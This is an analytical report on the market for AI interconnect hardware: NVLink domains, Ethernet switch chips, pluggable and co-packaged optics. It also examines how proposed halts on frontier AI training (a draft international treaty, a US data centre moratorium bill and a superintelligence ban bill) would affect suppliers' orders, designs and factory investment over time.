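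Broadcom expects AI revenue of about $115 billion in its 2027 financial year and $230 billion in 2028. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, expects networking to grow as fast as accelerators. If networking keeps its 27% share of AI revenue, it would bring in about $31 billion in 2027 and $62 billion in 2028.

Broadcom's non-AI chip revenue has hardly grown. *Q4 2025 Broadcom Inc Earnings Call* gives chip revenue of $37 billion for the 2025 financial year, including $20 billion from AI, which leaves $17 billion, or about $4.25 billion a quarter, from everything else. Non-AI chip revenue was about $4.1 billion in the quarter to August 2026, and Broadcom forecasts $4.3 billion for the next quarter. AI's share of chip revenue rose from 54% to 80% almost entirely because AI revenue grew.

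LightCounting estimates that AI clusters used $16.5 billion of optical Ethernet transceivers and CPO in 2025 and will use $26 billion in 2026 (Buckley, 2026, *AI scale-up raises the stakes for transceivers and CPO adoption*). These figures include scale-up and scale-out networks but exclude InfiniBand transceivers. LightCounting expects growth to slow after 2026 as cloud companies' investment settles down and shortages ease. It also thinks CPO for scale-up networks could exceed its forecasts between 2028 and 2031, with the largest cloud companies buying first.

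CPO is still a tiny part of the total. TrendForce put it at 0.5% of the optical modules in AI data centres in 2026, and the same share of $26 billion would be $130 million. Patel and colleagues forecast 10,000 to 15,000 NVIDIA switches and estimate $80,000 to $90,000 for the optics in each. That implies higher spending, of $0.8 billion to $1.35 billion, which is still less than two days of NVIDIA's data centre revenue.

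Adding these companies' revenues together would count some components twice, because when NVIDIA sells a switch with another company's lasers in it, both companies record a sale. The gap between Broadcom's $4.5 billion and NVIDIA's $17.5 billion also exaggerates how much more NVIDIA's customers use their networks, because Broadcom sells mostly chips while NVIDIA sells complete systems.

Suppliers are committing money on the assumption that growth will continue. NVIDIA's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter to October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. By May, NVIDIA had signed multi-year optics agreements with Coherent, Corning and Lumentum, which make lasers, fibre and other optical parts. Broadcom has expanded its laser factories and plans further large increases over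 the next two years.

### The customers behind the orders

Large cloud and consumer internet companies accounted for $60.1 billion of NVIDIA's data centre revenue in the October quarter. Smaller AI clouds, industrial companies, governments and other businesses made up the other $47.5 billion. Kress, NVIDIA's CFO, has cited the second group to argue that NVIDIA does not depend on a few giant companies. Estrada (2026) accepts this argument in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from customers beyond the largest clouds*.

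The two groups overlap. In August, Kress said the large cloud companies also rent capacity from the smaller ones, so some of the second group's purchases serve the first. In November, she said frontier labs had begun building their own data centres, which also count in the second group.

Established companies outside the technology industry buy much less. In the year to July 2026, the car industry spent $8 billion on NVIDIA systems for its own sites, and finance, manufacturing and health care together spent $7 billion. The combined $15 billion is about 5% of NVIDIA's data centre revenue over the same period. Most of these customers presumably want the systems for AI as well, but very few train frontier models.

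NVIDIA also helps its customers pay. By August it had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier labs, and it has promised some smaller cloud providers a minimum income from their data centres. In November its guarantees totalled $118 billion, according to 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's earnings call. Kress expects labs that rely on NVIDIA's financial backing to provide about a quarter of its business next year. In August she acknowledged that some would call this circular financing, but argued that demand was strong and that other customers could use the hardware if a lab failed to pay.

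The arrangement makes NVIDIA's revenue a weaker measure of what labs could afford on their own. Forecasts deserve even more caution, because NVIDIA and Broadcom want investors and suppliers to expect growth, and research firms such as LightCounting sell their reports to the industry whose growth they predict. Reported sales are better evidence, but they include some equipment that customers ordered for demand that has not yet arrived.

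### Training, experiments and serving

NVIDIA does not report revenue from training and inference separately (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). The sale of a rack would not show which of the two it was for, either. On the August call, Jensen Huang presented the 72-GPU rack as one system for preparing data, training models and running agents, and said this flexibility would keep a customer's investment useful for longer.

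The best public estimate of a single lab's computing spending is for 2024. In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing that year, with about $5 billion going to research and training and $2 billion to serving users. The final training runs of released models took only a minority of the $5 billion. The rest went to experiments, models OpenAI never released and other research.

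OpenAI's split, in which about 70% of computing goes to frontier development, does not hold across the industry, because many buyers serve models without training any at the frontier. OpenAI's own split has probably changed too, since labs now have far more users.

Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $81 billion by the end of October 2026, Kress said on the November call. If Anthropic spends between a third and a half of this on computing for its customers, serving them costs $27 billion to $40 billion a year, four to six times what OpenAI spent on all its computing in 2024. Kress also said that agents produce about 80% of tokens. That figure covers the work models do for users and excludes the computing used to train them.

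Orders for custom chips also suggest that much of the new capacity is for serving models. Broadcom plans to deliver 5 gigawatts of the TPU 8i, Google's inference chip, to Anthropic in 2027. It expects OpenAI to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño, a chip that Broadcom promotes for inference. Labs would be unlikely to order so many inference chips if most of their new capacity were for conventional training.

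But a chip for inference can also generate attempts for reinforcement learning. Suppose development uses 71% of a lab's computing, as at OpenAI in 2024, reinforcement learning takes up half of that, and generation takes 57% of the reinforcement learning time, as in the earlier example. This generation then uses 20% of the lab's computing. Sorting computing by type of work would count only 51% as training, while sorting it by purpose would count all 71%. Sorting by purpose is right for a halt on frontier training, because the halt would stop this generation too.

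Estimating the total for the whole industry also requires the share of computing that frontier developers use. Kress expects the main frontier labs to provide about 15% of NVIDIA's data centre revenue this year. Her figure may exclude the teams at Google and Meta that train similar models, as well as capacity that the labs rent from cloud companies. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments alone come to about 12 gigawatts of NVIDIA hardware, while NVIDIA expects its smaller cloud partners to have a combined 8 gigawatts installed by the end of 2026. The two figures are not directly comparable because OpenAI's includes plans up to 2030, but they suggest that 15% is too low for all frontier developers.

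The table assumes that these developers, including the teams at Google and Meta, use 30% to 60% of AI computing and spend 40% to 70% of their share on development. Their development work would therefore use 12% to 42% of all AI computing. The table also assumes that final training runs take a tenth to a third of development computing.

| Use of AI computing | Rough share |
|---|---|
| Final training runs of frontier models | 1–14% |
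| Experiments and other frontier development | 8–38% |
| Serving users and all other AI work | 58–88% |

The upper limit of 70% for development comes from OpenAI's spending in 2024. The other limits are judgements, and better data could change them considerably. The last row includes recommendation systems, scientific work and the training of smaller models. It is the largest row even in its least favourable case, though only modestly larger than frontier development.

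Spending on networks may not follow these shares exactly. A large training run must connect thousands of GPUs at full speed, while a server for one model may use a few dozen. Frontier training therefore probably accounts for a larger share of spending on scale-out switches and optics than of spending on processors. A difference is less likely inside the rack, because training and serving use the same NVLink spine.

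### Buyers outside AI

Cloud companies, telecoms operators and ordinary businesses still need faster links between computers. Their spending cannot replace AI spending, but it can pay for developing technology that AI hardware also uses.

**SerDes designs** have the widest market. Chip makers use these circuits in Ethernet switches, storage and the PCIe connections of ordinary servers, and can adapt one design for many products. Demand from ordinary cloud traffic helped fund most of the increase in lane speed before 2023. Broadcom earns $17 billion a year from chips outside AI, which is enough to support more development, but this revenue is not growing. Without AI, customers would probably wait longer between doublings of lane speed.

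**Ethernet switch chips** also have buyers outside AI, though those buyers are now the smaller group. Broadcom earned $4.5 billion from AI networking in the August quarter and $4.1 billion from all its chips outside AI, which include parts for broadband and storage. Even if all of that $4.1 billion came from switch chips, AI would account for 52% of the combined total. If only a quarter of it did, AI's share would be 81%. The comparison is imperfect because AI networking revenue also includes optical parts.

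Broadcom's Tomahawk Ultra is a more specialised switch chip, designed to connect accelerators with low latency. Customers began deploying it in the August quarter, some as a replacement for the general-purpose Tomahawk 5. Broadcom expects them to use it in scale-up networks in its 2027 financial year. A cloud company with ordinary traffic has less reason to buy such a chip, but it could use a Tomahawk 6.

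**Pluggable optics** connected ordinary data centres long before the AI boom, and telecoms operators use similar parts. LightCounting's $26 billion figure covers only AI clusters, not the whole market. But orders from AI clusters have grown so quickly that they determine how much capacity suppliers build. Laser makers could not keep up with these orders between 2023 and 2025.

Silicon photonics also has a market in pluggable transceivers, many of which already contain photonic chips. Lasers can go into either pluggables or co-packaged optics (CPO). TSMC's COUPE process depends more on AI demand, because it exists mainly to put optical engines next to large chips, and the companies that want this are building for AI. If CPO orders disappeared, factories that make photonic chips and lasers could still sell to makers of pluggables, but much of the investment in joining optics to processors would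 lose its purpose.

**CPO switches** have almost no customers outside AI. Before the AI boom, neither cloud companies nor supercomputing centres bought enough to sustain the technology, and Lambda's cluster serves AI customers. NVIDIA said on its November call that CPO had entered volume production, but the first buyers could still choose pluggable optics instead, because NVIDIA and its competitors also sell switches that use them. Serving models in large data centres could sustain some demand even without frontier training, since CPO saves power whatever the GPUs are doing.

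**Rack-scale domains** have scientific customers, but they now buy systems that NVIDIA developed for AI. Converge Digest's *nvidia ai infrastructure buildout accelerates* lists Solstice, a US Department of Energy supercomputer with 100,000 Blackwell GPUs. The largest buyers paid $3.1 million for a 72-GPU rack. At that price, 100,000 GPUs would cost about $4.3 billion, 13 times the department's contract for the Summit and Sierra supercomputers. NVIDIA's data centre business brings in that much in less than four days. Amazon's cloud division alone plans to add 2 million GPUs by mid-2028, 20 times Solstice's total.

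Businesses that use AI without training frontier models are a much larger market for these racks. In *Q3 2026 NVIDIA Corp Earnings Call* (November 2025), NVIDIA said the largest cloud companies were moving search, recommendations and content analysis to generative AI, and that this drove hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. It gave Meta's recommendation systems as an example. Recommendation models were already among the main workloads on Google's optical domains in 2022, so fast links between many accelerators can be useful for more than training chatbots.

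Most customers for AI serving still have alternatives to a 72-GPU rack. Kress said in November that companies renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, had paid up to twice the original price. The standard H100 server has an eight-GPU domain. She also said that rental prices for the newer B300 had risen by more than 60% since its launch, while the price of tokens had fallen by nearly 60% since May. Customers evidently want accelerators badly enough to pay more for old ones with small domains. High sales of NVL72 racks therefore do not prove that customers would pay separately for the larger domain, although the inference benchmarks show that many have good reason to.

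**Optical domains of several hundred accelerators** are harder to assess because NVIDIA does not yet sell one. Frontier developers have the clearest use for them, in training and serving very large models. Google's TPU 8i already combines copper and optical links in large domains designed for inference, and Anthropic's order for 5 gigawatts suggests that serving alone can justify the cost of such a network. The case for NVIDIA's NVL576 is weaker because its optical connections cost more per GPU than the mostly copper network in Google's TPU v4 did, and because a model the size of DeepSeek R1 gains little from more than 72 GPUs.

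### The market for each layer

The table shows the estimated share of spending on each layer that comes from outside AI and the share that is for frontier training. The frontier training range is AI's share of the layer multiplied by 12% to 42%. For the largest optical domains, the upper limit is 60%, because larger new models are the main reason to build them. The fourth column lists the smallest market that could probably sustain further development, even if more slowly.

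| Layer | From outside AI | For frontier training | Smallest market that could sustain it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SerDes designs | 20–50% | 5–35% | Ordinary cloud traffic | Use in servers, storage and switches; Broadcom's $17 billion a year from chips outside AI |
| Ethernet switch chips | 20–50% | 5–35% | Ordinary cloud traffic | Broadcom's quarterly revenue of $4.5 billion from AI networking and $4.1 billion from all chips outside AI |
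| Pluggable optics | 10–40% | 5–40% | Ordinary cloud traffic | Large sales before the AI boom; $26 billion from AI clusters in 2026. The outside share is a judgement |
| Silicon photonics | 10–40% | 5–40% | Pluggables for ordinary cloud traffic | Shared lasers and photonic chips. The outside share is a judgement |
| CPO switches | 0–5% | 10–40% | AI serving in large clusters | Few orders before AI; Lambda's cluster; power savings for any workload |
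| Rack-scale domains of up to 72 GPUs | 1–5% | 10–40% | AI serving | Inference benchmarks; Solstice would cost less than 2% of NVIDIA's annual data centre revenue |
| Optical domains of hundreds of accelerators | 0–5% | 10–60% | Serving very large models; NVIDIA's version may also need frontier training | Anthropic's TPU 8i order; small gains beyond 72 GPUs for models like R1 |

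## How a halt on frontier training would unfold over time

A halt would affect interconnect mainly by changing what companies may lawfully do with it, and existing proposals differ widely on this. One approach caps the computing used in a single training run, another limits the clusters companies may build, and a third stops advanced AI development altogether. No government has adopted any of them. Unless a law forbade the hardware itself, customers would notice little at first, because most products for the next year already exist or are nearly finished.

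### What each halt would leave lawful

The most detailed proposal for a ceiling on training comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that works on the dangers of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) outlines a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Companies could keep serving their existing models.

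The ceiling is low by present standards. DeepSeek's own figures imply that it used about 3.7 × 10^24 operations to train its V3 model in 2024. An NVL72 with Blackwell GPUs running at 40% of their peak speed would reach 10^24 operations in 161 days, and eight such racks would need 20 days. The largest lawful training run would therefore need neither a scale-up domain of more than 72 GPUs nor a scale-out network connecting thousands. Although the ceiling applies only to computing, it would end the kind of training that needs the most links.

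The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s together outside monitored facilities. One NVL72 rack is equivalent to 182 H100s by peak speed at 16-bit precision, so every such rack would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would check what its owner used it for.

That check could be difficult because inspectors would have to distinguish serving from reinforcement learning, which generates text in much the same way. Scher and colleagues propose inspectors with physical access and, later, tamper-resistant circuits on the chips. A cruder way to enforce a ceiling on computing would be to restrict the connections between racks, since one rack can serve most current models but is far too small for frontier training.

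A limit on the size of connected clusters would restrict interconnect directly. The bandwidth threshold in the US export rules of October 2022 is a partial precedent. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the US Senate in March, proposes a broader restriction. It would stop the "construction or upgrading" of AI data centres, whether they train or serve models, until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs and the environment.

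The bill covers any data centre that develops or runs AI models at scale. It also covers those that can draw more than 20 megawatts and either supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or use liquid cooling on the hardware. An NVL72 rack needs both that much power and liquid cooling. Owners could keep existing racks running but could not add new ones. They probably could not replace pluggable transceivers with CPO switches either, though the bill does not define "upgrading". A large liquid-cooled supercomputer would be covered even if it never ran an AI model, so the moratorium could shut out the scientific customers who bought the first NVLink systems.

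Suppliers could not easily turn to foreign customers, because the bill would also prohibit exports of chips and networking equipment for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the third approach in September 2026. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), their bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting work on a model and obtain approval before releasing it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison but no limit on computing or cluster size. Companies could build networks of any size but could not train new frontier models on them during the pause.

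It is less clear whether they could keep serving their current models. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems. But Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article against the bill, points to a clause that forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors themselves said today's models can automate such research, so read literally, the clause would ban some of the models that now create the demand for inference.

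Scher and colleagues would face a similar problem if they drafted their treaty today. They wrote in November 2025 that a halt would have to control inference as well as training once AI could substantially automate its own development. A year later METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research.

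| Kind of halt | Proposal | Serving existing models | Restriction on interconnect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on each training run | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Lawful, unless the models themselves are too dangerous | Indirect |
| Limit on clusters | Data Center Moratorium Act | Lawful on existing hardware | Direct, because owners could not install new networks |
| Stop on advanced development | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Disputed | Indirect |

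This timeline assumes that a worldwide ceiling on training takes effect in December 2026 and that serving models remains legal. If the United States stopped alone, labs elsewhere would still want hardware for training, though export controls might keep American companies from selling it to them. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

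### The first year: existing orders

Hardware already in production would probably keep shipping. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, reports that large cloud companies brought NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, half as long as the previous generation took. The Rubin Ultra NVL72 is due in 2027. Kress, now also NVIDIA's interim chief executive, said the company's supply agreements run to the end of the decade.

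NVIDIA's supply commitments of $390 billion would cover more than three years of production at the October quarter's rate, or nearly seven years if sales fell by half. At NVIDIA's usual gross margin of 75%, that quarter's revenue of $115.8 billion cost about $29 billion to produce. NVIDIA made the commitments expecting rapid growth, and in November it raised its forecast for revenue growth in its next financial year from 70% to about 75%. After a halt, it would have plenty of parts and a strong incentive to cut the prices of products made from them.

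Interconnect probably makes up only a small part of these commitments. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* put memory commitments alone at $160 billion, or 57% of all supply commitments at the time. Advanced chips and packaging must account for much of the rest.

NVIDIA's optics agreements are smaller, but they matter a great deal to the companies that make the lasers. In March, NVIDIA (2026) announced an agreement with Lumentum that includes a $2 billion investment, a commitment to buy several billion dollars of products, and rights to future capacity for advanced lasers. NVIDIA (2026) announced a similar agreement with Coherent the same day, which includes another $2 billion investment and also covers other optical networking products. Lumentum plans to build a new factory, and Coherent is expanding its existing ones in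 the United States.

SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia invests $4B in co-packaged optics suppliers Lumentum, Coherent* (2026) connects both investments to CPO. The $4 billion is three to five times the estimated value of the optics in all the CPO switches analysts expected NVIDIA to ship in 2026. NVIDIA was evidently paying for capacity it expected to need later, though both suppliers can also sell their lasers for pluggable transceivers.

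The published totals do not separate binding orders from flexible ones, so it is uncertain how much of this NVIDIA could cancel. The two optics agreements include purchase commitments, which oblige NVIDIA to buy, and rights to future capacity, which presumably do not. NVIDIA could not recover its $4 billion investment in the suppliers by cancelling orders. Both agreements are nonexclusive, so the suppliers could offer unused capacity to other customers.

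Even a binding order might not be delivered promptly. NVIDIA would need the same suppliers if demand recovered, and the suppliers would rather wait for a large customer than sue it. Postponements therefore seem more likely than cancellations, at least in the first year.

The kind of halt would also affect which contracts could be enforced. Under a ceiling on training, a customer could still lawfully buy and run a rack, so it would have a weak excuse for refusing delivery. Under a moratorium on data centres, the customer could argue that the law had made it impossible to install what it had ordered.

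NVIDIA has obligations to its customers too. Shilov puts its total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, or $150 billion excluding supply commitments. Most of that $150 billion is probably NVIDIA's $118 billion in guarantees, some of which protect the income of smaller cloud companies. If a lab stopped training and gave up racks it rented from one of these companies, NVIDIA might have to pay that company just as its own sales were falling.

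Owners could move their racks from training to serving within days or weeks. Users would probably get faster and cheaper answers in the first year of a halt, even if no one ordered more hardware.

### Years one to three: unfinished designs

A halt that began in December 2026 would interrupt several designs partway through. Money already spent on a design should not affect a company's decision to finish it. Suppose a switch chip has cost $900 million to develop and needs another $100 million. It is worth finishing if its sales will bring in at least $100 million more than it costs to manufacture. Designs close to completion could therefore survive a large fall in expected sales. Those that still needed new factories or had serious technical problems would be much easier to drop.

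Finishing a design does not guarantee production, as IBM showed when it gave up Blue Waters.

Feynman, the GPU generation that NVIDIA plans for 2028, would probably still reach the market, because companies that serve models would still want more efficient chips. It might arrive late, because NVIDIA would have a large supply of Rubin parts to use up first and its customers would no longer be competing to train the next model first. Each NVLink generation since 2016 has arrived with a new GPU, so a delay to Feynman would probably delay the faster links too.

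The 144-GPU Kyber rack, already late according to SemiAnalysis, is more vulnerable. NVIDIA would have to solve the problems with the rack's midplane for a smaller market, where many customers would have little use for more than 72 GPUs.

The optical NVL576 and NVL1152 seem most likely to disappear or become small experiments. They mainly suit very large models, and the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 training operations would make new ones impractical. DeepSeek-V3 needed about 250 billion operations per token, so a model like it could train on 4 trillion tokens under the ceiling, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used. A model that needed ten times as many operations per token could train on only 400 billion. Companies could still serve very large models trained before the halt, and some customers would want longer contexts, which also require more memory. But the size of new models would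 no longer be a reason to extend domains beyond one rack.

Google's optical networks have better prospects than NVIDIA's. Google would continue with optical scale-up, even if NVIDIA abandoned its own version, if Anthropic kept enough paying users to need the TPU 8i chips it has ordered.

NVIDIA's CPO switches for scale-out networks fall somewhere in between. They would also save power in a data centre that only serves models. But if NVIDIA dropped its optical domains, it would no longer need these switches as practice for scale-up CPO. A glut of lasers could also make pluggable transceivers cheaper, which would weaken the case for changing to CPO.

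### After three years: research and factories

By the end of 2029, NVIDIA would have sold or dropped most of the designs it had begun before the halt, and its supply agreements would be close to expiring. Further progress would depend on research and factories that companies had paid for during the halt without knowing how large the market would be.

A fall in revenue would not necessarily stop that research. If NVIDIA's networking revenue fell by half from the estimated $21 billion in the October quarter, to about $10.5 billion, it would be close to its January 2026 level. NVIDIA developed NVLink 6 and its first CPO switches when its networking revenue was lower than that. The company could afford to continue the research, provided it still expected customers for another generation.

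Factory construction is more sensitive to expectations, because a supplier must recover the whole cost of a plant from later sales and can easily postpone building it. The plants that Lumentum and Coherent are expanding could keep producing lasers, perhaps cheaply, but the companies would not build the next ones until they had orders to fill them. TrendForce's 2030 forecast for CPO assumes that suppliers keep expanding, so a halt could make it wrong even if every technical problem were solved.

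When a technology loses its customers, a long gap can follow before it is used again, as happened with CPO after IBM's Power 775. Copper and pluggables were still good enough then, so a new gap might be shorter, but a working design will not sustain a supply chain by itself. Engineers move to other projects and take with them much of what they know about aligning fibres or raising yields.

### An illustration of how demand could recover

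How long suppliers would have to wait depends on how much demand disappears and how fast serving grows afterwards. Suppose that a halt immediately removes a share s of the demand for AI computing, and that the remaining demand grows at a steady rate g a year. The old level returns after

t = ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln(1 + g)

years. If half of the demand disappears and serving grows by 60% a year, recovery takes about 1.5 years. At 30% a year it takes about 2.6. These are illustrations, not forecasts, and a loss of half is more severe than the estimate that frontier development uses 12% to 42% of AI computing.

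Hardware makers would have to wait longer than these figures suggest, because their sales come from additions to the world's computing capacity. After the halt, companies could serve more users on the racks that labs had used for training. They would need more racks only once those were full, and would then add capacity at the slower rate g.

Suppose that computing capacity had doubled every year before the halt. NVIDIA reported that its data centre revenue grew by 110% in the year to October 2026, so this is a reasonable round number. A quantity that grows by g a year increases at any moment by ln(1 + g) times its own size. If no one replaces old hardware, purchases return to their former level after

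T = ln(ln 2 / [(1 − s) ln(1 + g)]) / ln(1 + g)

years.

| Demand lost | Growth of the rest | Years until computing in use recovers | Years until hardware purchases recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 60% | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 42% | 60% | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 60% | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 30% | 2.6 | 6.3 |
| 50% | 10% | 7.3 | 28 |
| 70% | 30% | 4.6 | 8.3 |

The growth rate matters more than the size of the initial loss. At 60% growth, purchases recover within about two and a half years even if half of demand disappears, soon enough for many companies to keep their design teams together. At 30% growth, recovery takes more than six years, but existing orders and unfinished designs could support the industry for only about three.

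The last column is too pessimistic in some respects. Companies would still replace worn-out hardware, which would bring orders back sooner, especially in the slowest cases. They might also replace working racks if a new generation produced many more tokens for the same electricity, as NVIDIA says Rubin does. Rising rents for old GPUs suggest that customers who need hardware to serve models currently cannot get all they want. They might therefore quickly take over many of the racks that labs no longer needed.

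### Slower serving and faster exits

Demand for computing to serve users depends on how many tokens they want and how much computing each token takes. If the number of tokens doubles every year while the computing per token falls by 20%, total demand grows by 60%. If the computing per token falls by 35%, demand grows by only 30%. Better software could therefore move the industry from the fast recovery in the table to the slow one, even with the same number of users. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on AI algorithms. If those restrictions also slowed work on efficient inference, they would increase demand for hardware.

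The number of tokens might also grow more slowly without new models. Better models give people reasons to use AI for work that earlier ones could not do; agents, for example, became useful because models improved. But businesses take years to change how they work, and they could find many new uses for existing models. During a halt, they could also build a product around a model without worrying that it would be out of date in six months. Serving would probably grow quickly for a year or two and then slow down as customers ran out of easy uses, which the formula does not capture because it assumes constant growth.

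Much of the money behind frontier labs is a bet on future models, so a halt could lead investors to withdraw long before serving demand stopped growing. If several of the labs that rely on NVIDIA's financial backing failed at once, their racks would come onto the market at low prices and compete with new ones. The cheap hardware would help companies that serve models but hurt interconnect suppliers. The last row of the table, with 70% of demand lost and growth of 30%, is closest to this case.

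Investors could also overreact to a halt. Labs with many paying users, such as Anthropic, would still have income. Without new models to develop, they might even become more profitable for a while and could afford to buy more hardware for serving.

### If companies expect a short halt

Companies might keep building if they expected training to resume soon. An open letter from March 2023, signed by Elon Musk and others and quoted in the U.S. Senate bill, called for a pause of at least six months. Six months is short compared with the time needed to design a chip or build a factory, so a supplier that stopped work for that long would save little and might be late when its customers returned.

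Labs would have an even stronger reason to keep their orders. The first lab with a large cluster ready when the halt ended could train a new model before its rivals, and any lab that gave up its place in the queue might wait a long time to get it back. During the halt, labs could rent out the racks or use them to serve their own customers. Demand for large scale-up domains could be stronger in a short halt than in a long one, because the labs that want them most would still expect to train on them.

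But none of the three proposals sets an end date. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would last until a new federal department existed and had written its rules, and the data centre moratorium would last until Congress passed a law expressly ending it. Scher and colleagues would keep the restrictions until there was a field of alignment research with a years-long record of success, which they say could take decades. A company could expect a short halt under these terms only if it thought politicians would change their minds.

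Continued building might also make the halt stricter. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country with many chips could break their proposed agreement and start training before others could respond. They accept this risk so that people can keep using existing models. If companies spent the halt connecting more accelerators with faster links, a prohibited training run would take less time, and governments might decide to limit clusters after all.

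A halt that governments repeatedly extended by a few months could damage suppliers most. Suppliers would keep producing because they expected customers to return soon, and each extension would leave them with more unsold lasers, switches and racks. Once they stopped believing in a restart, they would have to cut production further than if they had expected a long halt from the beginning.

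## Whether interconnect gains would stall before other hardware gains

In a halt, supply agreements and half-finished designs would keep most AI hardware improving for a while, though some kinds would slow sooner than others. Whether interconnect would stall first depends on what counts as a stall, because interconnect improves in three ways that have not advanced in step. Domains can grow, as when NVIDIA's went from eight GPUs to 72. Each chip can get more bandwidth, as when Rubin doubled Blackwell's while the domain stayed at 72. Sending each bit can also cost less or use less energy, as CPO switches offer in scale-out networks.

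### The case for "first"

Rack-scale domains have almost no buyers outside AI, and within AI, training puts the most strain on links. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* attributes this to every GPU having to share its results before the next training step can begin. A halt would remove training but not serving, and companies that serve large MoE models would still want 72-GPU racks. The lack of outside buyers is a much bigger problem for domains that extend beyond one rack.

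There are also few buyers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be increasing their computing capacity faster than the rest of the industry. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. As the labs' share of the market grows, a halt could remove more orders at once.

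Rival systems and shared standards spread the cost of development over more suppliers. Besides UALink and ESUN, the industry now has agreements on optical parts, including Optical Compute Interconnect, which TechInsights' *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO)* covers. In SEMI's *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) at Scale*, Vikas Gupta of the chip maker GlobalFoundries describes such agreements and detachable fibres as groundwork for high-volume production. A factory that builds to a common specification can sell to AMD's customers if NVIDIA loses interest. But mostly the same labs and cloud companies buy all these systems, so standards offer little protection if they all stop buying.

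The largest scale-up domains also help the largest models most. Going from 72 GPUs to 576 would help a model much larger than DeepSeek R1 far more than it would help R1, and under a low limit on training, no one could train a successor to that larger model.

Better links would still have some value in a domain of constant size, but not much. Rubin's copper links take about 72 watts per GPU in each direction, and the laser links that Kohli and Teissier hope for would take 29. That would save 86 watts over both directions, at most about 4% of the power that a GPU and its share of a cluster draw. CPO in the scale-out network saves a similar percentage. Savings of this size would keep some engineers working on links, though probably not at the present pace.

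The last argument applies only to CPO, whose cost and yield depend on volume, which is still low. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Co-Packaged Optics Testing Faces Steep Data Center Ramp*, the industry has to go from one million units a year to tens of millions. Every design is currently different, and even the optical connectors vary between customers, so a test machine needs a separate alignment routine for each. A finished part has to pass an electrical test and an optical test, and if 90% pass each one independently, only 81% pass both. The two sets of results are usually stored in separate files, and engineers can take weeks to work out why yield has dropped. Siemens adds that manufacturers can rarely rework a faulty assembly, which makes each failure expensive.

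Such costs fall with production experience. Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of a unit falls by 20% every time total output doubles. A unit would then cost 64% of the original price after two doublings and 33% after five. If production stopped after the second doubling, CPO would remain about twice as expensive as it would have been after the fifth.

Some of the practice comes from elsewhere, however, because makers of pluggable transceivers also use lasers and photonic chips. Advantest, which sells test machines, told Semiconductor Engineering that customers can upgrade the testers they already own. CPO is also progressing slowly even without a halt. Lightwave's *Co-packaged optics deployments will start in 2026, says Cignal AI* reports that the analyst firm expected the first deployments in 2026 but large-scale use only after three to five years. GII Research's *The Global Co-Packaged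 Optics Market 2027-2037* warns that NVIDIA's large-scale production could slip to 2028 or 2029 because of problems with repairs, reliability and test yield. A halt would therefore lengthen a delay that engineering problems had already caused, and it would be hard to tell afterwards how much of the delay was due to lost demand.

### Domain size, bandwidth and cost in each kind of halt

**Larger scale-up domains** are the interconnect gain most likely to stall. If training runs were capped, NVIDIA's domains would probably stay at 72 GPUs, or 144 if the Kyber rack succeeds, while Google's could keep growing if revenue from serving models paid for the expansion.

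If a law limited clusters, whether interconnect stalled first would depend on what the law restricted. The data centre moratorium proposed in the US Senate would keep out new accelerators and memory as well as new links. No hardware gain would reach American data centres, so interconnect would not stall before the others. But a law that capped the number of accelerators a company may connect would stop domains and clusters from growing while chips kept improving, so interconnect would stall first almost by definition.

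A halt to advanced development would have much the same effect as a ceiling, as long as companies could still serve their models. If the law also banned serving those models, then accelerators, their memory and the links between them would all lose most of their customers at the same time.

**Bandwidth per chip** would probably rise for one more generation under a ceiling or a stop that allowed serving, because NVIDIA's Feynman GPUs would bring the increase. After that, designers would have less reason to add more. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, 14 times the bandwidth shortened the time per output token by at most 9%. Links and memory also share limited space at the edge of the chip, and a designer who cared only about serving might give more of it to memory. Bandwidth would still grow, because demand from ordinary cloud traffic funds faster lanes, but more slowly than it has since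 2016.

A cap on connected accelerators could have the opposite effect. An owner who may connect only 1,000 chips wants each one to be as fast as possible, with links fast enough to keep up. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids this by counting chips in H100 equivalents. Under a data centre moratorium, suppliers could keep designing faster links but would have very few buyers.

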